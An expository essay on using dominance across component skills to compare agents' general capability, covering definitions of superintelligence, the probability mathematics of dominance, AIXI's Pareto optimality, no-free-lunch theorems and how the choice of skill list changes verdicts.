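# Dominance across all component skills as a test of general superiority, and how to compare AI systems with uneven skill profiles

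## What it means to call one agent more capable than another

General capability is the ability of an agent (a person, an animal, a company or a computer program) to do well across many kinds of task. Ranking two agents by general capability is harder than deciding which plays better chess, because each may be better at different tasks. But if one agent is at least as good as the other at every task and better at some, it is more capable. This relation, called dominance, lets us rank some pairs of agents without judging which tasks matter most. Several of the best-known definitions of superintelligence (intelligence far above the human level) rely on dominance or a looser form of it. Dominance often cannot rank AI systems against people, because these systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

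Three imaginary agents show when the dominance rule works and when it doesn't. Each has a score out of 100 on three component skills, the parts of general capability that a comparison measures separately.

| Agent | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 25 |

An agent's row of scores is its skill profile. Agent X dominates agent Y when X scores at least as high as Y on every component skill and higher on at least one. A dominates C because it scores higher on all three skills. B also dominates C, even though it leads by only 5 points on the first skill. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A leads by 25 points on two skills and B leads by 35 on the third.

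Dominance therefore gives a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. C ranks below both A and B, but A and B are unranked relative to each other. They are not tied, because a small improvement in A would break a tie, whereas A could go from 90 to 95 on the first skill and still not dominate B. Any single number computed from the profiles gives a total order, which ranks every pair, possibly with ties. The plain average puts A (70) above B (65) and both above C (about 47). Ranking by each agent's lowest score puts B above A.

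The kind of order we assume affects how we picture progress in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) criticise what they call the linear model, which places all intelligent beings on one scale that AI climbs from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence. On a single scale, a machine that starts below a person and ends above must equal that person at some point, unless it jumps. But suppose the person has B's scores, and the machine starts with C's, moves to A's and finishes at (95, 95, 70). The person dominates the machine at first, then neither dominates the other, and finally the machine dominates the person. There doesn't have to be a date on which the machine "reached" B's level. According to an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI, and…*, AI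 will probably be vastly superhuman at some important tasks and weaker than people at others before it matches them at every task.

### Definitions that rest on dominance

The literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. The definitions based on dominance go back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which requires dominance by a wide margin.

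Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, including designing machines, so he did not have to show separately that the machine would be good at engineering. He argued that it could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But the argument needs only that one ability. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at designing machines but wrote poor poetry would start the same process, as long as engineering did not depend on whatever the poetry lacked. Good suspected that there was some dependence, and thought that natural language, or something like it, might be essential to scientific imagination.

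The philosopher Nick Bostrom also defines superintelligence as superiority across a range of domains, but his wording varies. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom (2009), a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, required superiority in "every significant cognitive domain". His later book of the same name has two more versions. One, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The other, which Wilks (2019) quotes in a Gresham College lecture, covers only "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks notes that Bostrom admits the definition is vague, and that it needs the word "many" because computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks such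 as arithmetic and chess.

"Practically every", "virtually all" and "many" all allow exceptions. So does "every significant", because someone has to decide which domains are significant. These qualifiers are easily lost in retelling. For example, Neil Lawrence's review of the book, *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), describes superintelligence as outperforming humans in every intelligent capability they express. More recent writing keeps the qualifier and refers explicitly to dominance. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* reserves the label "very generally superhuman" for AIs that "greatly dominate humans in virtually all cognitive tasks".

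Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), takes more care over the levels. The entry *Superintelligent* on Arbital sets out a ladder for performance within one domain:

- subhuman: worse than most people;
- par-human: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others;
- weakly superhuman: better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time;
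- strongly superhuman: better than everyone by a significant margin;
- optimal: as good as it is possible to be.

Arbital's definition requires a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. Including optimal performance fixes a fault in Good's wording, because no machine can far surpass a competent person at tic-tac-toe, where correct play on both sides ends in a draw. Arbital's definition accepts that draw, just as the dominance rule accepts equal scores on some skills if the agent leads on another.

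Arbital also draws strong conclusions from the condition that a superintelligence is superior in every domain, without exception. A superintelligence could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but no human should be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low, because the machine would use whatever the human knew to correct the error. Likewise, if a person can find a plan with higher expected utility for the machine than another plan, where utility is a numerical measure of how well an outcome serves the machine's goals, the person should doubt that the machine will choose the worse plan. This reasoning is much less reliable for a machine that is superior in only "virtually all" domains. The plan might fall in one of the remaining domains, and an observer who does not know which domains those are cannot tell when to trust the inference.

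### Which domains, how many exceptions, compared with whom

The choice of domains can by itself decide whether one agent dominates another. Bostrom remarks, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do. If sonar is on the list, people do not dominate bats. The phrase "domains of interest" presumably excludes sonar, but the interests in question are human ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard this as special pleading for humans, who cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

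These definitions also don't specify how many domains count as "virtually all." Suppose two machines each trail people in a single domain, one at writing limericks and the other at noticing when someone is lying to it. By a simple count they are equally close to dominance, though the second gap looks far more serious. The definitions don't limit how far a machine may trail people in the domains where it does worse.

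Good's phrase "any man however clever" seems to compare the machine with one person at a time, but a machine that dominates every person must match or beat the best performer in each skill. To dominate two people with the profiles of A and B, for example, it needs scores of at least (90, 90, 65), which neither of them has. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* accepts this consequence for its own top-expert standard, noting that no human has this type of intelligence and that only a large collection of top experts, combined, would have it. The expert surveys reported in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) use a much lower standard, defining human-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

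Comparing a system with humanity working together is a different test again, because A and B as a team need not perform at exactly (90, 90, 65). They might check each other's work and do better, or get in each other's way and do worse. In 1998 Bostrom used something close to dominance to exclude groups from the category of superintelligence. He argued that companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but that they are not intellects and in many fields do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 Bostrom allowed groups to qualify. The EA Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* repeats the definition from his book, which describes a system of many smaller intellects whose "overall performance", across a wide range of general domains, is far beyond that of every cognitive system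 in existence today. Being very bad at conversation might no longer disqualify such a system, because "overall performance" can be read as a total in which strengths in some domains make up for a weakness in another.

For a similar reason, it is hard to rank the book's three forms of superintelligence: a much faster mind, a very large collective and a mind of higher quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains that each is especially good at different kinds of task, so their skill profiles would probably cross. It adds that a quality superintelligence could do things humans cannot do in practice "without necessarily being better or faster at the things humans can do". On that reading, a superintelligence need not dominate people across all skills. Bostrom treats the three as equal in what they could eventually bring about, since each could in time build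 the others, but this does not rank their present skills.

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* compares an AI with its own programmers and operators, who are the relevant humans for some purposes. A chess computer of 1966 could do nothing that a human master could not. Chess computers of 1986 were still definitely weaker than the master but could produce some surprising moves, which an operator who is stronger overall may still fail to anticipate.

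Cost can also change a comparison. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, an older OpenAI model that scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles where the average paid online worker scored about 64%. The model attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and produced 5.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while a person could solve the puzzles for about $5 each. It was more accurate than the average worker, but if efficiency counts as another skill, people are ahead on that skill and neither dominates the other.

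### Success on the whole

Another tradition compares agents by how much they can do overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an agent generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They cite related definitions, including that of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose 2007 measure averages an agent's success over many environments. No finite agent could achieve every goal in every environment, and humans fail almost at once in the deep sea or interstellar space. On this view, an agent that often loses to another on particular tasks can still be much more capable overall.

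Under the broad definition, somebody has to decide how much each goal and environment counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such weighting is arbitrary, so they accept the definition but reject the single scale. Their argument seems right as a warning about precise scores, but less convincing as a reason to give up on ranking agents with crossing profiles, because people rank such agents all the time. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, beat the world champion and could do almost nothing else. Its profile crosses that of any ordinary adult, yet almost everyone would readily call the adult more generally intelligent. If a human can lose to a machine at chess and still be superior overall, it is odd to insist that a machine must win at everything, or nearly everything, before it can be superior to us.

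Even within chess, the stronger player can be worse at a component skill. Chess engines are now so strong that Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 from two pawns down. Yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* presents a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A human can see that it is a draw, while the engine Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White. If we divide chess into winning games and judging blocked positions, Stockfish does not dominate human players, though everyone would still expect it to beat them. If a generally superior agent need not be better at every skill, then ranking A against B requires a rule for which skills the superior agent can be worse at, and by how much.

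## How the dominance rule works and how often it gives a verdict

Suppose a comparison covers d component skills, and agents A and B have skill profiles (a₁, …, a_d) and (b₁, …, b_d). A dominates B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every skill i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one. Weak dominance drops the second condition, so it allows a tie on every skill. Strict dominance requires aᵢ > bᵢ for every skill.

Two agents with identical profiles weakly dominate each other, but neither dominates the other. A machine that draws with people at tic-tac-toe and beats them at everything else dominates them, but not strictly.

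Many fields use the same relation under different names. Chen, Hwang and Tsai (2018) explain in *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* that economists and engineers call an undominated option Pareto optimal, statisticians call it admissible, and database researchers call the set of undominated entries the skyline. A traveller who wants a cheap hotel near the beach can use a skyline search to discard every hotel for which another is at least as cheap and as close, and better on at least one count, but must still choose among the rest.

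Dominance is transitive. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then aᵢ ≥ bᵢ ≥ cᵢ on every skill, and A is strictly ahead of C wherever it is strictly ahead of B. Being unranked is not transitive. In the earlier example, A scores (90, 90, 30) and B scores (65, 65, 65), so neither dominates the other. If A improves to 95 on the first skill, it is still unranked relative to B, but it dominates its old version.

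The rule needs no weights because it never offsets a deficit on one skill with a lead on another. It also doesn't depend on the units used for each skill. If testers mark the third skill out of 200 instead of 100, A's profile becomes (90, 90, 60) and B's becomes (65, 65, 130). On the plain average, A led by 70 to 65 before the change, and B leads by about 87 to 80 after it. The dominance relations don't change under this or any other rescaling that keeps each skill's scores in the same order.

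But the rescaling has to keep different scores different. If the testers report only whether an agent reached 60 points, A passes two tests and B passes all three, so B dominates A. The pass mark hides A's 25-point leads. Coarse grading can therefore create dominance between agents whose profiles actually cross, and so can a test on which many agents get full marks.

### Agreement among all aggregate scores

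An aggregate score is non-decreasing if raising an agent's result on one skill, while leaving the others unchanged, never lowers the aggregate. Examples include the plain average, any weighted average without negative weights, the lowest score in the profile, and the highest. A weakly dominates B if and only if every non-decreasing aggregate score ranks A at least as high as B.

To prove the equivalence, first suppose that A weakly dominates B. Raising B's skills to A's levels one at a time never lowers a non-decreasing aggregate, so A's total is at least as high as B's. Conversely, suppose that every non-decreasing aggregate ranks A at least as high as B. Counting only skill 1 is one such aggregate, so a₁ ≥ b₁. The same argument applies to every other skill, so A weakly dominates B.

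People who disagree about how much mathematics matters compared with conversation can still agree on a ranking when one agent dominates the other, as long as they all assume that getting better at a skill never makes an agent worse overall. Some scores break that assumption, such as one that rewards evenness by subtracting the gap between an agent's best and worst skills from its average. B, with 65 on all three skills, gets 65. If B improves to 100 on the first skill, its average rises to about 77 but the gap becomes 35, so its total falls to about 42.

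When two profiles cross, changing the weights in a weighted average is enough to change which system comes first. If the third skill has weight w and the first two share the rest equally, A's total is 90 − 60w and B's is 65 whatever w is. A comes first if w is below 5/12 (about 0.42), and B if it is above. The same thing happens with any two crossing profiles, because each system comes first when nearly all the weight is on a skill where it leads. This works even if every skill must have some weight.

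If an agent comes first on a weighted average that gives every skill a positive weight, no other agent dominates it, because a dominating agent would have a higher average. But some undominated agents don't come first under any weights. Suppose three agents have the profiles (100, 0), (0, 100) and (40, 40). Neither of the first two dominates the third, but whatever the weights, one of them averages at least 50 and beats the third agent's 40.

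### Two agents at random

In a simple probability model, dominance quickly becomes rare as the number of skills grows. The model assumes that agents A and B are drawn at random from the same population, that there are no ties, and that skills are independent, so an agent's score on one skill gives no information about its scores on the others. A leads on any given skill with probability 1/2, so it leads on all d skills with probability 1/2ᵈ. B has the same chance, so one dominates the other with probability 2/2ᵈ, which is 25% for three skills and about 0.2% for ten. The distribution of scores on each skill doesn't affect this result, because dominance depends only on which agent scores higher.

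Coarse grading makes dominance much more common because the tests register fewer of the differences between the same agents. If each of the ten tests is graded only pass or fail, and half the population passes each one, then A does at least as well as B on a given test with probability 3/4, and one of the two dominates the other about 11% of the time.

Independence is a harsh assumption, because agents that are good at one cognitive skill are often good at others. Suppose instead that scores are normally distributed and that every pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5. We can then treat each score as the sum of a general part, which is the same for all of an agent's skills, and a specific part, which is independent for each skill. The two parts have equal variance.

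A's score minus B's score on skill i is G + Sᵢ, where G is the difference between their general parts and Sᵢ is the difference between their specific parts. A dominates B when G + Sᵢ is positive for every i, which means G is larger than every −Sᵢ. G and the d values of −Sᵢ are independent draws from the same normal distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and the chance that G is the largest is 1/(d + 1). B is equally likely to dominate A, so the probability that one dominates the other is 2/(d + 1), or about 18% for ten skills.

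| Number of skills | Independent skills | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10% |

For other positive correlations, *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) uses a general formula. If the correlation is ρ, the probability that A leads on all d skills is the expected value of Φ(Z√(ρ/(1 − ρ)))ᵈ, where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable falls below x. When ρ = 0.5, the square root equals 1, and Φ(Z) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected value of its dth power is then 1/(d + 1), which agrees with the argument above.

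Pinasco and colleagues also prove that for large d the probability of dominance shrinks roughly in proportion to d^(1 − 1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors. The decline is proportional to 1/d³ at a correlation of 0.25 and 1/d at 0.5. At 0.8 it is very slow, and evaluating the formula numerically for ten skills gives about a 46% chance that one agent dominates the other. If skills are independent, each extra skill halves the probability. How often one AI system dominates another therefore depends heavily on how strongly their skills correlate, which has to be measured.

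These figures also assume that both agents are equally likely to lead on each skill, which is often false of the comparisons people care about. For example, people may expect a new AI system to beat an old one on most tests. If A leads B on each of ten independent skills with probability 0.9, it dominates B with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To have an even chance of dominating B, A needs a probability of about 0.93 on each skill, and with fifty skills it needs about 0.986. When the list of skills is long, an agent can be very likely to lead on any particular skill and still be unlikely to dominate.

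### Larger groups

Let M(n, d) be the expected number of undominated agents in a group of n agents with d independent skills and no ties. With one skill, only the best agent is undominated, so M(n, 1) = 1.

For more skills, line the agents up from best to worst on one of them. An agent can be dominated only by someone ahead of it in the line. The kth agent is therefore undominated if none of the k − 1 agents ahead dominates it on the remaining d − 1 skills. Its place in the line gives no information about those skills, so this happens with probability M(k, d − 1)/k. Adding up these probabilities gives the recursion

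M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n.

With two skills, the average number of undominated agents in a group of n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 3.6 for a group of 20. For the same group of 20, the average is about 7.3 with three skills, 14.2 with five and 19.7 with ten.

A cruder calculation confirms that the last figure is at least 19.6. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of agents, and the first agent in a pair dominates the second with probability 1/1,024. The expected number of dominance relations in the group is therefore about 0.37. Each dominated agent accounts for at least one of these relations, so on average at most 0.37 of the 20 agents are dominated.

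Chen and colleagues use an equivalent recursion that is easier to compute for large groups:

M(n, d) = [H(1) M(n, d − 1) + H(2) M(n, d − 2) + … + H(d − 1) M(n, 1)] / (d − 1),

where H(j) = 1 + 1/2ʲ + 1/3ʲ + … + 1/nʲ. For ten skills they get about 94 undominated agents out of 100, 765 out of 1,000 and 25,113 out of 100,000. Larger groups have a smaller share of undominated agents, because each agent faces more rivals that might dominate it, but the number keeps growing. Even with 100 million agents, more than a million are undominated.

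Trade-offs between skills make dominance rarer still. Chen and colleagues also consider random profiles whose scores cannot add up to more than a fixed total, so a very high score on one skill leaves less room for the others. With only six such skills, about 95 agents in a group of 100 and 863 in a group of 1,000 are undominated, which is more than with ten independent skills.

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, studied what happens when the number of skills grows with the size of the group, and found the point at which dominance disappears from a large group. With n agents and independent skills, the threshold is 2 log₂ n skills, or about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of n. If the number of skills exceeds the threshold by c, the number of dominated agents approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events,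 with mean 1/2ᶜ. Well beyond the threshold, there are almost certainly no dominated agents.

Doubling the group raises the threshold by only two skills. The threshold is about 20 skills for 1,000 agents, 40 for a million and 66 for the world's 8 billion people. If human skills were independent, almost certainly no one would dominate anyone else on a list of 80 skills.

A particular agent is likely to become undominated much sooner, once the list passes about ln n skills, according to earlier work that Ilienko and Jin cite. Between the two thresholds, almost all agents are undominated, but a large group still includes many dominated ones. As the list grows, the last dominated agents to disappear are those with exactly one superior. Agents with exactly two superiors disappear earlier, at about 2.718 ln n skills, and Ilienko and Jin show that the same threshold applies to any fixed number of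 superiors from two upwards.

The number of dominated agents also varies between random groups of the same size. *From Gaussian to stable and back* (Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues, 2026) shows that the form of this variation changes more than once as skills are added. It follows a bell curve until the number of skills reaches about 2.315 ln n. From there to about 2.462 ln n, extreme results are more common than under a bell curve, because a rare agent with high scores on everything can dominate a very large number of others. The variation then follows a bell curve again until close to the final threshold of 2.885 ln n, where it follows the Poisson distribution instead.

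Dominance is much more common when skills are positively correlated. For 20 agents with independent skills, the expected number of dominance relations falls below one with nine skills. If the skills have a correlation of 0.5, the expected number is 380/(d + 1), which falls below one only with 380 skills. Even with this correlation, dominance on a list of ten skills ranks only about 35 of the 190 pairs in the group on average.

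### Every computable environment

The list of skills has been finite so far, but theorists of general intelligence have also studied an infinite list that includes every task a computer program could implement. They model each task as an environment, which receives an agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards between 0 and 1. A policy is a complete rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. If each computable environment is a component skill, a policy's skill profile is the infinite list of its values.

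The best-known agent in this theory is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive weight, with larger weights for simpler environments, and acts to maximise the weighted sum of its values across them. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that no policy dominates an agent of this kind. The proof is the argument about weighted averages given earlier. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment, and better in one, would have a higher weighted sum, but AIXI already has the highest possible sum.

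Hutter considered Pareto optimality necessary for an agent that aims to be optimal. He also proved that AIXI satisfies a "balanced" version, meaning that if another policy beats AIXI in some environments, its weighted losses elsewhere are at least as large as its weighted gains.

Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is undominated over the class of all computable environments (Theorem 18). Being undominated in this setting is therefore no evidence that a policy is good.

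1. Q must do better than P in at least one environment. So there is a first point at which the two policies, after exactly the same history of actions, observations and rewards, choose different actions. Suppose that P goes left there and Q goes right.
2. Construct a new environment that replays the observations and rewards from that history. If the agent then goes left, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it does anything else, it receives 0 for ever.
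3. P and Q receive the same rewards up to the choice. After it, P receives the maximum and Q receives nothing, so P has the higher value in this environment.
4. The new environment is computable, because a program needs to store only a finite history and one action. This is true even if P itself is not computable. The environment is therefore on the list, and Q does worse than P in it, which contradicts the assumption that Q dominates P.

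Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". P has one against every rival, though it may need a different one for each. A teacher would create something similar for Alice by copying an exam's answer key from her paper, including her mistakes. Any student who correctly answered a question Alice got wrong would lose a mark. If the list of skills includes an exam like this for every student, no student can dominate another who answers differently.

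The theorem also holds for much smaller classes of environments that exclude those no one could build, because a buddy environment needs only a finite number of internal states. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extended the theorem to policies that choose actions at random. In that case, the buddy environment rewards an action that P is more likely to take than Q is, and P's advantage is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities.

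Hutter's earlier theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy dominates it, is still true. But no policy dominates an agent that always goes left, or the policy that minimises the weighted sum AIXI maximises. Leike and Hutter call that second policy AIXI's "twin sister". Since the best and worst policies by AIXI's own measure are both Pareto optimal, Pareto optimality cannot show that AIXI is optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn in the presence of other agents, still lists it among AIXI's favourable properties, which is correct but gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

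AIXI does have the highest weighted sum of rewards across environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes its optimality this way and notes that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every individual environment. The weights, however, depend on which reference computer is used to measure simplicity. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of that choice.

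Leike argues that one objective standard remains, asymptotic optimality. A policy meets it if, in every environment, its value eventually approaches the best value still available from its current position. AIXI can fail to meet this standard because it may stop exploring too early. Leike proves that Thompson sampling meets it. This method repeatedly picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses an approximate form of the same standard.

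Asymptotic optimality restores something like weak dominance in the long run, but it compares a policy only with what is still possible, so an agent that has ruined its prospects can meet the standard easily. Leike and Hutter point out that a policy can satisfy one version of the standard by entering a trap, where rewards are low, escape is impossible and the best remaining course of action is simple.

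For ordinary comparisons, Theorem 18 implies that one agent can dominate another that behaves differently only if the list of tasks leaves out some computable tasks. It is fine to leave out an exam that uses Alice's mistakes as its answer key.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems give a similar result about averages. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that all algorithms for learning from data or searching among possible solutions perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that makes three predictions, each with two possible outcomes. Whatever the algorithm, across the eight possible sequences of outcomes it gets all three predictions right in one sequence, two right in three sequences, one right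 in another three, and none right in the last. Its average error is therefore 1/2, the same as for random guessing.

If two algorithms have equal averages over the same equally weighted problems, neither dominates the other, because a dominant algorithm would have a higher average. Theorem 18 does not require equal averages. Under AIXI's unequal weights, some policies do much better overall than others, but none dominates another.

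One algorithm can still be better than another in practice. Suppose the task is to find the lowest point in a landscape. Averaged over every possible landscape, an algorithm that walks downhill does no better than one that walks uphill, but most of those landscapes are random jumbles of heights. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when all algorithms must have the same average performance over a set of equally likely problems. For each problem in the set, the set must also include every version made by shuffling that problem's values among its possible solutions. A set containing only mountain ranges does not meet this condition, because shuffling the heights of a mountain range can produce a landscape that is not a mountain range. Igel and Toussaint argue that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to meet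 it either.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the related point that a preference for simple explanations is enough for learning to succeed on data with a simple structure. Wolpert accepts that real problems need not be equally likely, but warns that this alone doesn't show which algorithm to use. Unequal probabilities could just as well favour the algorithm that moves uphill, so anyone who recommends moving downhill has to argue that it works on the problems people actually face.

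## How the list of skills decides the result

The dominance rule needs a list of skills but no weights, and people who use different lists can reach different verdicts about the same two agents. Researchers have taken lists from the psychology of human abilities, from ratings of what test questions require, and from records of what people do at work.

### Where the lists come from

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory classifies human cognitive abilities. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of test results, mainly using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at one kind of visual puzzle also tend to be good at another, the two tests probably measure the same ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities below those.

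Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used the theory to define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list has ten broad abilities. Three cover what people learn: mathematics, general knowledge, and reading and writing. Another three concern memory: working memory (holding information in mind while using it), storing long-term memories, and retrieving them later. The other four are visual processing, auditory processing, speed and on-the-spot reasoning.

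Each broad ability counts for 10% of the overall score and includes narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, covers deduction, induction, planning, working out what other people believe, and adapting to unstated rules. Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch off their list because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. Google DeepMind has a different list of ten faculties.

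Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, started from the demands of individual questions. They wrote 18 rating guides, of which eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover branches of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty (how unusual a question is and how much work it contains). Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with three example questions at every level. For example, in a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for it might rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the guides to 16,108 questions from existing AI tests. Zhou and colleagues then estimated a system's ability on each scale from how its success rate fell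 as the demand rose.

Zhou and colleagues' simplest way to predict success is a dominance test. They predict that a system will succeed on a question when its abilities weakly dominate the question's demands, meaning that it meets or exceeds the demand on every scale. For example, they predict that a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its 2 on the second scale falls short of the required 4 and its surplus on the third doesn't help. They get better predictions from a statistical model trained on the demand levels.

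Zhou and colleagues have no scale for working memory or processing speed, because they consider these meaningful for people but not very informative about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues include both among the ten abilities they test. If two systems give identical answers and one is faster, the faster system dominates on the Hendrycks list, but the two are tied on the Zhou list.

Lists of occupational tasks draw on surveys of workers and databases of occupations. Tolan and colleagues, whose method Zhou and colleagues extended, took tasks from both and from AI tests, then marked which of a set of cognitive abilities each task needed. One occupational task usually needs several. Preparing a tax return takes reading, arithmetic, some law, and the sense to ask the client about a missing form. A preparer who is slow at arithmetic but knows the law very well may do the job as well as anyone,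 and a score for the whole task won't show the weakness in arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities partly so that strength in one can't mask weakness in another. They also warn that their list doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate. Occupational lists also leave out anything nobody is paid to do and any work that no person could do.

### Splitting and merging skills

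People who agree on what a list should cover may still divide it differently. In the earlier example, A scores (90, 90, 30) and C scores (60, 55, 25), so A dominates C. Suppose the third skill is visual perception, and the testers split it into two equally weighted skills, reading text in images and counting objects. A scores 50 on reading and 10 on counting, and C scores 20 on reading and 30 on counting. A no longer dominates C, because C scores higher on counting.

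| Agent | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Reading text in images | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 20 | 30 |

Both agents' answers are unchanged, and the averages of the halves are still 30 and 25, but A no longer dominates C, because C counts better.

Splitting a skill in this way can remove dominance but never create it, because if A does at least as well as C on both halves, its average across them must be at least as high. Merging has the opposite effect. If we average the last two columns of the table, A dominates C again.

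A system with a large lead on a skill can still trail on part of it when testers split the skill in two. B scores 65 on the third skill and C scores 25, but B might score 100 and 30 on the two halves while C scores 0 and 50. Because C averages 25, it can score at most 50 on either half, so a rival needs an average of at least 75 to be sure of matching C on both. If testers keep splitting until each entry is a single question marked right or wrong, A dominates C only if A correctly answers every question that C does and at least one more.

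Merging skills also brings back the weights that the dominance rule seemed to avoid by comparing systems entry by entry, because an entry that combines several tests has to weight them. A's profile crosses B's (65, 65, 65). If we merge the second and third skills with equal weights, A scores 60 on the merged skill and B scores 65, so the profiles still cross. If the second skill gets three quarters of the weight, A scores 75 on the merged skill and dominates B.

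*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example. It tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. On its strictest measure of consistency, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 86.9% and its GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. Across the test's four categories, Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on mathematics, spatial tasks and vision but scored lower on reasoning and language (83.7% against 88.9%). That last category is small, so the gap could easily be chance. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score in every category, tying for first in reasoning and language, so it dominates the other 17 models on this list of four. The test also has 20 narrower subcategories, and GPT-6.2 Astra would no longer dominate all 17 on that longer list if any of them beat it in even one subcategory.

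### Is any division natural?

Factor analysis groups skills using data instead of someone's opinion, but the data describe differences between people. Scores on two tests may correlate because the tests use the same parts of the brain, or because schools teach both skills to the same children. Neither reason has to apply to a machine. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll categories are well supported as a description of people, but that is only weak evidence that they are the right categories for AI.

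Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes this as working from "a sample of one", since human intelligence is the only general intelligence we can study. Bakshi includes only properties that any general intelligence would need and merges those that overlap, which reduced 30 candidates to 23. These rules are sensible, but there is no second example to check them against, so whether a property is necessary remains a matter of argument.

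One criticism of lists based on human psychology is that they omit what machines do well. The ten abilities in the Hendrycks list, for example, don't include holding a thousand conversations at once. Its scores also stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that outdoes every living mathematician scores no higher in mathematics than one that just reaches that level.

Such lists can also miss weaknesses that people don't have. A person who can do calculus can almost always count the mugs in a photograph, so an examiner who has tested someone's calculus has little reason to test their counting. Both research teams adjusted their lists for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues include hallucination, the tendency to state invented facts, under memory retrieval. Zhou and colleagues rate how unusual a question is because a model may answer a familiar one from memory of its training data.

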